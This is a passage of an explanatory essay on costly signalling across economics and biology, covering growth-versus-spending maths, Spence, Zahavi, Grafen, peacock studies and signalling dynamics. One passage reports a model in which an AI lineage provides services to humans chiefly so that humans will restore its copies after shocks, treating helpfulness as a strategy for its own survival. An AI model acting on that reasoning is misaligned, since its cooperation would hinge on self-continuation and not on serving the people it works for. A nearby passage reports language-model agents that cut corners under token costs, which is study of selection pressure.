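# Costly signalling and consumption that raises competitive fitness

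## Why spending can beat reinvestment

Costly signalling conveys information through expenditure. A sender has a quality that others cannot observe directly, such as health, wealth, skill or an intention to stay in business. A receiver has to decide whether to mate with the sender, lend to it, buy from it or license it. If the sender can do something observable whose cost or consequences differ between good and bad senders, the receiver can learn from it. Biologists and economists call such an act a costly signal. Biologists have used the idea to explain the peacock's train, and economists have applied it to luxury goods, advertising and dividends.

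Much of this activity is visible expenditure, meaning resources that an agent spends where others can see and does not reinvest in its own productive capacity. This looks like a disadvantage when growth decides who wins. A peacock could turn the nutrients in its train into muscle, and a company could build a plant with the money it pays out to shareholders. Whether the spender can still come out ahead depends on growth rates.

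### The compounding argument

Suppose two agents start with equal assets and each earns 10 per cent a year on them. They differ only in their reinvestment share, the fraction of income an agent puts back into productive capacity. The first reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent a year, while the second reinvests 80 per cent and grows at 8 per cent. After 50 years the first has 117 times its starting assets and the second has 47 times, so the first owns 71 per cent of the total. After 250 years the first owns 99 per cent. The second agent's assets keep growing, but any lasting gap in growth rates, however small, eventually leaves the faster-growing agent with almost everything.

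Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, reached a similar conclusion about families that face the same interest rate but differ in patience. Those who discount the future at less than that rate keep accumulating capital until more income is of no use to them, and the others run down their capital. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow, in which the most patient household owns the entire capital stock after some finite time.

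Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply the same argument to an economy that AI has fully automated. In the past, they argue, accumulation by the rich tended to correct itself, because extra machines are worth little without workers to use them. Once machines can replace labour, that correction stops, and almost everything goes to those among the initially wealthy who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. The savings rate alone decides the outcome only if returns are equal, so they suppose that the best AI advisers make everyone's investment decisions. They do expect some inequality in returns to persist, for instance because only large investors can buy into private companies, but that inequality depends on how much an owner has, not on what the owner spends.

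All these versions assume that the return on an agent's assets is unaffected by how the agent uses the income it does not reinvest.

### When the return depends on spending

Let c be the share of income that an agent spends visibly, and let R(c) be the yearly return on the capital it has built up by reinvesting. If the agent reinvests whatever it does not spend, its growth rate is

g = (1 − c)R(c)

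With a constant R, every unit of spending lowers growth and the compounding argument holds. If R rises with c, the agent reinvests a smaller share of a larger income. An agent that spends a fifth of its income needs a return of 12.5 per cent to grow as fast as one that earns 10 per cent and reinvests everything, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. At a return of 14 per cent, it grows at 11.2 per cent and after 50 years has about 202 times its starting assets, compared with 117 times for the full reinvestor.

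To find the best level of spending, differentiate g with respect to c and set the result to zero. That gives −R(c) + (1 − c)R′(c) = 0, or

R′(c)/R(c) = 1/(1 − c)

The left side is the proportional rise in the return from a little more spending, and the right side is the proportional fall in what is left to reinvest. If an agent already spends 20 per cent of its income on display and spends one more percentage point, its reinvestment falls from 80 to 79 per cent of income, a loss of 1.25 per cent. The extra spending is worthwhile only if it raises the return by a larger proportion, say from 10 per cent to more than 10.125 per cent. For an agent that already spends 50 per cent, each extra percentage point must raise the return by more than 2 per cent. The required rise grows with spending, so if the benefits of spending also diminish, there is a single best level of spending.

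If R(c) = 0.10(1 + 2√c), for example, the return is 10 per cent with no spending and rises with c, quickly at first and then more slowly. The optimum condition becomes 3c + √c = 1, so the best c is about 19 per cent.

| Share of income spent, c | Return, R(c) | Growth, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| 19% | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| 70% | 26.7% | 8.0% |

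Over 50 years, an agent that spends the optimal share grows its assets roughly 1,160-fold, about ten times as much as an agent that spends nothing. Spending beats full reinvestment as long as the share spent is below about 61 per cent.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the choice of a square root partly determines the result. Its slope at zero is infinite, so a small enough amount of spending always raises growth. Other curves give the opposite result. With R(c) = 0.10(1 + 0.5c), an agent that spends 20 per cent of its income raises its return to 11 per cent but grows at 8.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it spends nothing, and the best c is zero. In general, where benefits diminish, some spending raises growth only if spending the first 1 per cent of income raises the return by more than 1 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to above 10.1 per cent. The formula also assumes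 that rivals do not change their behaviour. If they match the spending, the gain may disappear.

### How spending can raise the return

The return can rise because the sender gets more or better partners. An animal's partners are mates, and growth means more copies of its genes. A company's partners are suppliers, skilled employees or other firms that bring something its own capital lacks.

Cheaper credit raises a company's profit by lowering the interest on its debt. A company that has 100 of its own money and 100 of debt, and earns 10 per cent on both, makes 20 before interest. If lenders charge 8 per cent, it keeps 12. If they come to trust it and charge 5 per cent, it keeps 15 with the same machines.

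More customers raise the return when capacity would otherwise stand idle, as in a hotel that has to heat its rooms even when they are empty. Fewer legal obstacles have a similar effect. A plant that would earn 10 per cent in a full year earns 7.5 per cent if it waits three months for a permit. An owner who could reliably remove that wait could therefore spend up to a quarter of income each year doing so and still grow at least as fast as by waiting and reinvesting everything.

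In each of these cases the return rises because a receiver changes its decision, and spending can cause that change by informing the receiver or by persuading it. A restaurant that takes an expensive ten-year lease gives diners a reason to think it expects them to come back, which helps them judge the restaurant. A lavish dinner, on the other hand, may persuade a buyer to sign a contract without telling the buyer anything useful about the goods. Much visible spending does neither and is simply consumption. An owner who buys a painting because she likes it gets pleasure from it but no higher return, however many visitors see it. Such spending raises c without changing R, so the compounding argument applies to it in full. A single purchase can combine all three, which makes them hard to separate in evidence.

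Whether spending informs or persuades makes no difference to the sender's growth today, because only the rise in R enters the formula, but it can affect later returns. A bank that keeps losing money on loans to borrowers with impressive offices has a reason to stop looking at offices, and if it does, the return to an impressive office falls back. Receivers have a reason to keep responding to a signal that tells them something true, provided that bad senders don't find it worthwhile to send the same signal.

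### Growth when agents can fail

So far every year has been alike, but real agents have good and bad years and sometimes fail, so the average return is a poor guide to which agents win. An agent whose assets rise by 60 per cent in good years and fall by 50 per cent in equally common bad years earns 5 per cent on average, yet loses a fifth of its assets over one good year and one bad year. Competitive fitness therefore means an agent's long-run growth rate, in assets or copies, relative to its rivals and counting the risk of failure. Spending can raise fitness by making failure less likely or easier to recover from, even if it earns nothing in an ordinary year.

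*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models such a case with a lineage of AI systems, many running copies that share one policy and so can fail together. Each copy either reinvests all its resources in replication or spends a fraction k of them on a service to humans, such as public-health work. In each cycle, a shock hits every copy with probability p. After a shock the lineage needs restoring, and humans may prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

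Suppose humans can tell exactly which copies helped, give no rewards in normal times, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The share of copies that should provide the service is p/k, where p is the probability of a shock and k is the fraction of a copy's resources the service uses. If p/k exceeds one, all copies should provide it. With a 5 per cent chance of a shock and a service that uses half of a copy's resources, one copy in ten should provide it, and the lineage gives up 5 per cent of its normal income, equal to the probability of a shock. A lineage that reinvested everything would grow faster than this one in each normal cycle but disappear at the first shock.

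With the same numbers, the paper's formulas imply that the best share falls to zero if humans direct restoration to the right copies 91 per cent of the time or less, or if the lineage can restore itself at a little over a tenth of the human capacity. The spending benefits the sender only while receivers can see who did it and the sender still needs them. The service in the model is useful to humans in itself, so the result does not show that pure display would earn the same protection.

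Spending can also make failure more likely, because it drains reserves. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected present value of their dividends. Such a firm caps its retained earnings, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that follow other rules and retain more have a chance of surviving indefinitely. A full account of R(c) would have to weigh this risk against any goodwill the spending buys.

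### What market selection favours

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms need positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits. The old claim in economics that competition weeds out wasteful spenders is therefore often overstated. Survival depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, whatever its motives. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon all the traffic is on that road, though no traveller knew which one to choose. By the same reasoning, a firm can gain from visible spending without intending it as a signal, and a wasteful firm can last a long time if its rivals are no better.

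Blume and Easley made this criterion precise for investors in 1992, showing that markets select among rules for saving and investing by the expected growth rate of wealth share that each rule produces. Their 2007 survey restates the result. An investor who saves at the highest rate and also bets according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. This adds accurate beliefs to the compounding argument, and their effect can outweigh that of the saving rate. In Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a trader's prospects of survival depend on patience minus a measure of error in beliefs, at least where traders can insure against every outcome and total resources stay within bounds. If an event has a true chance of 50 per cent, a trader who puts it at 60 per cent falls behind an accurate one by about 2 per cent a period. The accurate trader can consume roughly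 that much more of its wealth each period and still keep up.

*A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* found the same trade-off in simulations. Investors who maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth could save less than rivals who followed a textbook portfolio rule and still take over the market, as long as the gap in saving stayed below a threshold. That threshold rose as dividends became more volatile. In both cases, though, the lower saver wins because it invests better, despite consuming more. These results show that the investor with the highest reinvestment share doesn't always win, but they give no evidence that spending itself raises returns.

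Selection closely followed what the environment paid for in an experiment with language models, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI agents, differing only in their standing instructions, answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds for 100 units of currency an answer. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule. When each wrong answer carried a fine of 500 units, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The rewording may have caused some of that rise, since accuracy also drifted upwards in a control without selection. When errors were free but each token of output (a word or part of one) cost one unit, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent and output roughly halved. Agents that kept working through the sums tended to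 go bankrupt, because the extra tokens cost money and earned nothing. Neither market both charged for the work and rewarded its result, the combination that the growth formula describes.

This kind of selection makes it hard to learn from the survivors. Alchian pointed out that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, including conventions such as "proper" advertising policy. But some firms survive by luck, and the more uncertain the world is, the more of them there are. Causation may also run backwards. A company that earns 20 per cent for some other reason can easily afford a grand head office, so high earnings and grand head offices would be correlated even if the offices never brought in any customers.

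## What keeps a costly signal honest

Lenders can learn something from a company's grand head office only if weak companies don't find it worthwhile to build one too. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when that condition holds, using education as his example. An employer can see how much schooling an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence assumed that schooling doesn't raise anyone's output, so that he could isolate its role as a signal.

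### Spence's two conditions

In his example, a low-productivity applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a high-productivity applicant is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the low-productivity applicant 1 and the high-productivity applicant 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is highly productive, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants will then get either y* units or none, because units short of y* or beyond it add cost without raising pay. Low-productivity applicants get none if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. High-productivity applicants get y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2.

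Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types send different signals.

The same two conditions apply to any signal. Suppose that being taken for a high type is worth 10, and that each unit of signal costs a low type 3 and a high type 1. A low type does not send the signal if it would cost at least 10, so the signal must be at least 10/3 (about 3.33) units. A high type will send up to 10 units. The smallest signal that separates the types is therefore about 3.33 units, which costs the high type about 3.33 and leaves it about 6.67.

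The high type must spend the prize multiplied by the ratio of its unit cost to the low type's, here 10 × 1/3. If a unit cost the low type 30, a signal of 0.33 units would be enough and the high type would keep 9.67. If a unit cost both types 3, no signal of any size would be worth sending for the high type but not for the low type.

Types with equal costs can still separate if they gain different amounts from being believed. Suppose each unit of the signal costs everyone 1, and being taken for a high type is worth 10 to a real high type but only 4 to a low type, perhaps because customers leave once they have tried its product. Any signal between 4 and 10 units then separates them.

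Sorting can leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's applicants are low types and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, low types get 1, and high types get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so they too are left with less than 1.5. High types gain from signalling only when they are scarce enough. If 80 per cent of applicants are low types, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, while a high type who meets a standard of 1.1 units of education keeps 1.45.

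A higher standard can last even though it sorts people no better than a lower one and uses up more resources. Spence showed that two groups with identical abilities and costs could face different standards if the employer can tell them apart, for example 1.1 units of education for men and 1.9 for women. Each group's results would confirm the employer's beliefs about it.

Spending can also persist when it carries no information. Suppose half the applicants are low types and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is one of them. Everyone then buys 0.4 units to avoid the lower wage, and the employer learns nothing. This outcome, called a pooling equilibrium, can exist even if education costs everyone the same. Therefore, even if every successful applicant has bought a signal, this isn't evidence that the signal sorts applicants by type.

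### The handicap principle

Biologists met the same problem in mate choice. A peahen benefits from a healthy mate but can't observe health directly, and every male benefits from looking healthy. Zahavi (1975) proposed in *Mate Selection* that the burden of the peacock's train solves this problem. He assumed that the train makes a male more conspicuous to predators and slower to escape them. A male who survives with one has therefore passed a test, which is harder the larger his train is.

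Suppose that half of all males are strong, and that 80 per cent of strong males but only 20 per cent of weak ones survive a season with a full train. A female who picks any survivor with a full train gets a strong mate 80 per cent of the time, even though she can't judge strength. Zahavi accepted that she would do better with an equally strong male who had no train, but without the train she would have no assurance that he was strong.

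He also argued that the signal should be a burden. If a harmless marker happened to go with good genes, evolution could break the link, and weak males could come to display the marker. A burden is harder to fake because any male who displays it also has to bear it. This argument became the handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they are costly or wasteful to produce. In a 1997 book, Amotz and Avishag Zahavi emphasised waste, writing that "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste". The argument is persuasive in its strongest form, since someone who burns 1,000 pounds must have had 1,000 pounds, and nobody poorer can copy the act.

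One problem with the proposal, however, is that a female who chooses a burdened male may pass his burden to her offspring. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, describe three early models that tested whether her gain in offspring quality could outweigh this loss, none of which supported Zahavi's proposal. They also recount Richard Dawkins's objection that if burdens were attractive in themselves, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye.

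In 1977 Zahavi added that males might adjust their displays to their own condition, because a display of a given size costs a male in good condition less. Weak males then do better by displaying less, so selection doesn't have to kill those that display too much. Penn and Számadó treat this as a separate hypothesis, and it closely resembles Spence's model.

### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave this second idea a mathematical form. Each male has a true quality q, which he can't change, and a level of advertising a, which can evolve to depend on q. Females observe a and infer a perceived quality p. In Grafen's worked example, the male's fitness is

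w = p^r × q^a

The term q^a is his chance of surviving, and p^r is his mating success if he survives. The constant r measures how strongly females favour the males they rate highly. Because the two terms are multiplied, a male's attractiveness contributes nothing if he dies.

Advertising reduces a weaker male's chance of survival by a larger proportion. A male of quality 0.8 who raises his advertising level a from 1 to 2 cuts his chance of survival from 80 to 64 per cent, a loss of a fifth. For a male of quality 0.2, the same increase cuts it from 20 to 4 per cent, a loss of four fifths.

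At equilibrium, each male advertises until a little more would cost him as much in survival as it brings in matings, and females infer his quality correctly. If q₀ is the quality of the worst male and a₀ the minimum level of advertising, a male of quality q advertises at

a = a₀ − r ln(ln q / ln q₀)

With r = 3, q₀ = 0.2 and a₀ = 1, this gives the following results.

| Quality, q | Advertising, a | Survival at minimum advertising | Survival at equilibrium | Mating success if alive (worst male = 1) | Fitness (worst male = 1) |
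|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 40% | 8.5% | 8 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 60% | 10.3% | 27 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 80% | 21.3% | 64 | 68 |

The best males give up most of their natural survival advantage and still have by far the highest fitness. If a male of quality 0.4 advertised like a male of quality 0.8, his mating success would rise eightfold, but his chance of surviving would fall from 8.5 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, so his fitness would drop from 3.4 to about 0.6.

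Choosier females make advertising more extreme. With r = 4, the best male advertises at 8.9 and survives only 14 per cent of the time. The quality of the worst males matters too, because each male has to advertise enough to deter those just below him. Grafen found that as the worst males' quality approaches zero, advertising by all the better males increases without limit. He also solved a version in which females care about a male's survival after advertising, so his lower survival harms them too. Males then advertise less but still honestly, which partly answers the early objection about heredity.

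Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi, and that persuasive signalling "necessarily involves waste". His verbal argument starts from a stable outcome, where no male can gain by advertising slightly more. More advertising would make females rate him more highly, so it must also cost him something. Since better males advertise more, and each male's level is stable, the extra cost must be lower for better males.

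This reasoning applies to the next unit of advertising. It doesn't show that the units a male already displays greatly reduced his chance of survival. In the example, they do so because of the formula q^a. Each unit, from the first to the last, removes a fifth of the remaining survival chance of a male of quality 0.8, whether he is honest or exaggerating.

### Honesty depends on the cost of cheating

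The earlier example with a prize of 10 illustrates the objection. The low type stays out because 3.33 units would cost it 10. The high type's unit cost affects only whether the high type is willing to signal, and a lower cost can only make it more willing. If that cost falls from 1 to zero, the low type still stays out and the high type keeps all 10. The signal is just as honest if the cost is negative. If each unit brings the high type a side benefit of 0.5, as exercise might for a healthy animal, the high type ends up with at least 11.67.

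So signals can be honest without any cost to honest senders, and a high cost to them doesn't produce honesty, as the case in which both types bore a cost of 3 showed. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, described an extreme case in which claiming any quality up to one's true quality is free, while claiming more is fatal. Everyone then claims their true quality, and nobody bears a cost.

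Real costs rarely jump from zero to death, but a smooth curve can come close. Suppose a sender of quality q gains s from being taken for quality s, and that making the claim costs

(1/k)e^(k(s − q))

where k controls how abruptly the cost rises. Claiming slightly more always brings in 1 per extra unit of quality. The marginal cost is e^(k(s − q)), which is below 1 for claims under the truth, exactly 1 at the truth and above 1 beyond it. Every sender therefore claims its true quality, and pays 1/k for doing so. If k = 1 the honest sender pays 1, and if k = 100 it pays 0.01. At k = 100, exaggerating by 0.05 would gain the sender 0.05 and cost it about 1.47 more.

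Lachmann and colleagues proved a general version of this result and applied it to Grafen's own model. They replaced q^a with a cost that rises sharply around each male's true quality, which kept the signals fully informative and cut the honest male's cost to below 0.01. In the earlier *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann had found honest, cost-free signals in a standard model of an animal asking a relative for help. All participants did better with these signals than with the costly ones considered in previous work.

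A general formula followed in Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. A sender of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource and gains B(z) from it. The receiver would do best to give ẑ, while the sender would like more. To make the sender ask for exactly ẑ, signalling must add a further term T to its fitness:

T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

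The second term cancels the sender's gain from asking for slightly more. The third term, when ε is above zero, makes fitness peak at the honest request. D(q) is what signalling adds to or takes from an honest sender's fitness. It is the same for every request the sender might make, so it doesn't change which request is best. D(q) can therefore be negative, zero or positive without affecting whether honesty is stable. Számadó and colleagues found the same in models like Grafen's, where survival and mating success multiply.

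The explicit terms rule out only small departures from honesty, so the remaining terms must also make large lies unprofitable. A sender with a very negative D(q) might prefer not to signal at all, so there is an upper limit on the cost an honest sender can bear, but honesty does not require a minimum cost.

### When honest signals are still expensive

Whether a low-cost honest signal can exist depends on whether nature or society can impose costs mainly on dishonest signallers. Suppose a nestling's begging attracts predators that threaten hungry and well-fed chicks equally. The cost then can't fall mainly on the chick that exaggerates its hunger, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging is costly in this case. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, show that the classic prediction of a unique cost for honest begging depends on assuming, as in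 this example, that the cost is unrelated to the chick's condition.

When a signal takes little to produce, receivers can still keep it honest by punishing false claims, provided they can check them. Male sparrows have black bibs that seem to indicate fighting ability, although biologists still argue about the evidence. The feathers take little energy to grow, but rivals can test a male by starting a fight, and other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows up only later, in her offspring, and only probabilistically. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect costly signals mainly in one-off encounters, about qualities nobody can verify, or when the gain from lying exceeds any likely punishment.

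Another advantage of penalties imposed by receivers, such as attacks by rivals, is that senders can't reduce them by producing the signal more efficiently. When the cost comes from producing the signal, evolution favours senders who can produce it with less effort, and a series of such innovations may eventually let low types send it too. But receivers make mistakes, and if they sometimes punish honest senders, honest signalling becomes costly again. A severe penalty therefore works best when the signal is precise.

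### Evidence from tails and trains

*Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (Andersson, 1982) reports an experiment that altered a signal, the tail of male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya, which grows to about half a metre. Andersson divided 36 males into groups of four. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres, lengthened another's by about 25 centimetres by gluing on feathers, cut and reattached a third's to check whether handling and glue made a difference, and left the fourth intact. The treatment groups had done about equally well before the experiment, but afterwards the males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests. Males with shortened tails kept their territories and went on displaying, so the difference seems to come from female choice.

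Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, interpret Andersson's experiment as direct evidence against the handicap principle, because a long tail was a beneficial investment. That goes too far, since Zahavi also expected females to prefer the larger ornament. The experiment does establish that females respond to the tail itself and that false feathers can fool them. If males don't normally grow such tails, the reason must be the cost of growing and carrying them, or some limit on what a male can grow. Honesty depends on whether a longer tail harms a weak male more than a strong one, which Andersson didn't measure.

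Several studies have measured the burden of the peacock's train, and it looks surprisingly small. Askew (2014), in *The elaborate plumage in peacocks is not such a drag*, measured the mechanical power of peacocks taking off before and after he removed their trains, and found no significant difference. The train made up 6.9 per cent of body weight and doubled one kind of air resistance, but overcoming this resistance took only about 0.1 per cent of the power needed for flight.

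The peacock's train does not appear to make walking harder. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, measured the birds' energy use from their breathing and found that peacocks with trains used less energy to move than those without, both in total and per kilogram of body mass. Wilkinson, Thavarajah and Codd (2015), in *The metabolic cost of walking on an incline in the Peacock*, had already found that peacocks walked uphill more efficiently than any other bird previously studied, despite their trains.

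Predators also don't seem to single out males with full trains. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* (2019) reviewed earlier field studies and found no sign of extra risk. Leopards in one region took far fewer wild peafowl than expected from the birds' abundance. Birds were most at risk in their first year, while males don't grow a full train until their third or fourth. In one feral population, the adult males that predators caught tended to have relatively small trains.

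These results are strong evidence against the idea that the train is an obvious burden on movement and survival. They are weaker evidence against Grafen's model, which also predicts that the males with the best displays have the highest overall fitness. Strong males may carry large trains easily while weak males would suffer badly under them, and comparing males with naturally grown trains can't rule this out. Growing the feathers is also a burden, which measurements of walking and flight don't capture.

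Lachmann and colleagues concluded in 2001 that how much an honest sender loses by signalling is a poor test of the theory, because any value is compatible with honesty. They argued that researchers should instead alter signals and measure the consequences of a false one. For the peacock, this would mean giving large trains to males in poor and in good condition and comparing how much each group loses.

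*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment with people that varied the cost of sending a signal separately from the trade-off facing low- and high-quality senders. The trade-off affected honesty much more than the cost did. When it favoured high-quality senders, communication was highly reliable even if signalling earned them a bonus. Because the experimenters set these payoffs, the result is evidence about how people respond to incentives, but it doesn't show which incentives are common in nature.

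### What survives of the handicap principle

Some biologists still use "handicap" for a narrower claim. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, describes the handicap hypothesis as the idea that signals impose survival costs which high-quality individuals can bear more easily. He concedes that Zahavi used the word for several ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. A 2014 paper by Biernaskie and colleagues treats the potential cost of faking as the core of costly signalling theory. By that definition, a sparrow's low-cost bib fits the theory as well as a costly ornament does.

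In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) extend the theory in this direction, starting from traits that increase with quality for reasons unrelated to communication. Healthier animals might grow larger, for example, and receivers can use size as a cue before any animal has evolved to exaggerate it. Biernaskie and colleagues derive both extravagant handicaps and effectively cost-free signals from one theory, and trace the difference to how the trait began.

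Számadó and colleagues propose replacing Zahavi's account with "signalling trade-off theory", in which honesty comes from trade-offs that differ with the sender's condition. A sender faces a trade-off when it can't increase one component of fitness, such as mating success, without reducing another, such as survival. Experiments can distinguish the two accounts, because the new theory predicts that a costly signal will be unreliable if the trade-off is the same for every sender, and that a cost-free or beneficial signal will be reliable if the trade-off favours high-quality senders. They also use the theory to explain deception, which they expect where condition-dependent trade-offs are absent.

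Much of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides agree that a sender who would fake a signal must stand to lose more than it gains by doing so, and Zahavi's 1977 idea already pointed that way. But the older wording did affect research. Penn and Számadó complain that biologists spent decades measuring how much energy signals use and debating how much they should use, though no model had predicted an amount. The narrow version of the principle is well supported in theory, but the claim that waste makes signals honest is not.

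### Why waste earns nothing

If two signals keep out low-quality senders equally well, receivers have the same reason to respond to either, and the sender whose signal uses fewer resources has more left to reinvest. If selection leads to honest signalling at all, it should therefore favour efficient signals.

Efficiency here means a wide gap between the types' costs. Suppose a new technique cuts the unit costs in the earlier example from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest separating signal rises from 3.33 to 33.3 units, and the high type still spends 3.33. If the technique cuts only the high type's unit cost to 0.1, the high type spends 0.33.

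A sender can't always reduce its signal alone. If receivers expect 5 units, a high type that sends 3.33 looks like a low type, so it sends 5, even though the extra 1.67 conveys no information. Such waste can persist in Spence's model. The high type gains from the receivers' response, but it would be better off if they expected less.

Burned money, meaning spending that affects the receiver only by showing that the money was spent, seems to be an exception. It costs every type the same, so it can separate them only if high types gain more from being believed. If the prize is worth 10 to a high type and 4 to a low type, burning 4 is enough. Even then, the money doesn't have to be destroyed. A pledge that only a low type expects to forfeit would deter low types just as well, and it could be returned to the high type afterwards.

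Useful spending can also be an honest signal, though not every useful purchase will be. Penn and Számadó ask why rich people who want to display their wealth don't buy useful things that poorer people can't afford. Spence gives part of the answer. He noted that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. The spending has to be useful mainly to the high type. For example, a skilled builder can put up a show house and sell it at a profit, while an unskilled one would lose money on the same project. The house therefore separates the two builders, which burning the same sum might not do.

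## Whether selection produces costly signals

Spence and Grafen showed that an honest signal can last once everybody uses it, but they did not show how its use would start. Suppose that no worker in Spence's job market buys education and no employer pays extra for it. A worker who buys some bears the cost and earns no more. An employer who offers a wage of 2 to educated workers and 1 to everyone else finds no educated workers and loses the others to rivals who offer the average of 1.5. Neither gains by changing alone, so the market can stay without a signal even though an honest one would be stable.

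Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that biologists have often mistaken an explanation of why a behaviour lasts for an explanation of how it arose. They add that if a high cost keeps a signal stable only by making it hard to evolve, cost is probably the wrong explanation for the signals found in nature.

### Replicator dynamics

The most common model of how populations move between outcomes is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average spread and the others shrink. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns π, and the population's average is π̄, the share changes at the rate

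x(π − π̄)

If 10 per cent of senders use a strategy that earns 1.2 while the average sender earns 1, the strategy's share grows by about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or two percentage points, in a generation. The earnings can be offspring, or profits that lead others to imitate the strategy. In a signalling game, senders and receivers form two populations, and each strategy's earnings depend on the current mix of strategies in the other population.

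Where several outcomes are stable, the starting mix of strategies decides which one the population reaches. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. Researchers estimate its size by simulating many random starting populations and counting how many reach that outcome. Even a sender and receiver who want the same thing can fail to communicate fully. Huttegger and Zollman describe a game with three equally likely situations, three signals and three possible responses, in which 5 per cent of starting populations ended with only partial communication.

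Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (2013) applied the replicator dynamics to Spence's model. Workers choose between no education and a single level e, and employers either ignore education or trust it completely. If e is between 1 and 2, the outcome without education is stable, and so is the honest outcome, in which high-productivity workers buy education and others do not. High-productivity workers gain from education only if more than a fraction e/2 of employers trust it. Employers gain from trusting it only if enough workers follow the honest rule.

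With e = 1.1 and equal numbers of each type, these thresholds are 55 per cent of employers and half of workers. A population that falls short of both goes back to no education. With e = 1.8, the threshold for employers rises to 90 per cent, so a costlier signal is harder to start. Wagner found that the honest outcome had a small basin of attraction, also under the best-response dynamic, in which a few players at a time switch to whatever would earn most against the current population.

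Some models of learning give a different result. Wagner cites work by Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth in which players have limited memories and random changes occur. In the long run, their markets are almost always at the least costly honest signal. Random changes can eventually move a market out of the outcome without signals, although that may take a very long time.

Wagner's results also suggest that wasteful standards can give way to lower ones. Suppose every high-productivity worker buys 1.9 units of education, though 1.1 would be enough to deter low-productivity workers. An employer who would accept 1.1 does just as well as one who insists on 1.9, because nobody applies with an amount in between. Selection therefore does not remove the lenient employers. Once they make up more than 60 per cent of employers, high-productivity workers gain by dropping to 1.1. Under the replicator dynamics,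 the lower standard had the larger basin of attraction, although the higher one could survive. Under the best-response dynamic, only the lowest honest standard was stable.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Most of the biological work on this question uses the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised in 1991 as a simpler version of Grafen's model. He named it after the Elizabethan soldier and poet. As Maynard Smith told the story on Web of Stories, the wounded Sidney gave his water bottle to another wounded man, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." The difficulty is that a man who is only thirsty would also want the water.

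Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe a game between a parent with some food and a child who is either needy or healthy. The child knows which it is, and can send a costly signal or stay silent. The parent sees only whether the child signals, and then gives the food or keeps it.

| Letter | Meaning | Example value |
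|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the child is needy | 0.4 |
| a | Fitness a needy child loses if it gets no food | 0.9 |
| b | Fitness a healthy child loses if it gets no food | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of the signal to the child | 0.15 |
| d | Fitness the parent loses by giving the food | 0.3 |
| k | Relatedness of parent and child | 0.5 |

Here c is the cost of the signal, whereas in the growth formula it was the share of income spent visibly. A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Without the food, its fitness is 1 − a if it is needy and 1 − b if it is healthy. In each case, signalling reduces the child's fitness by c. The parent's fitness is 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − d if it gives the food away. Because relatives share genes, each player's payoff is its own fitness plus k times the other's.

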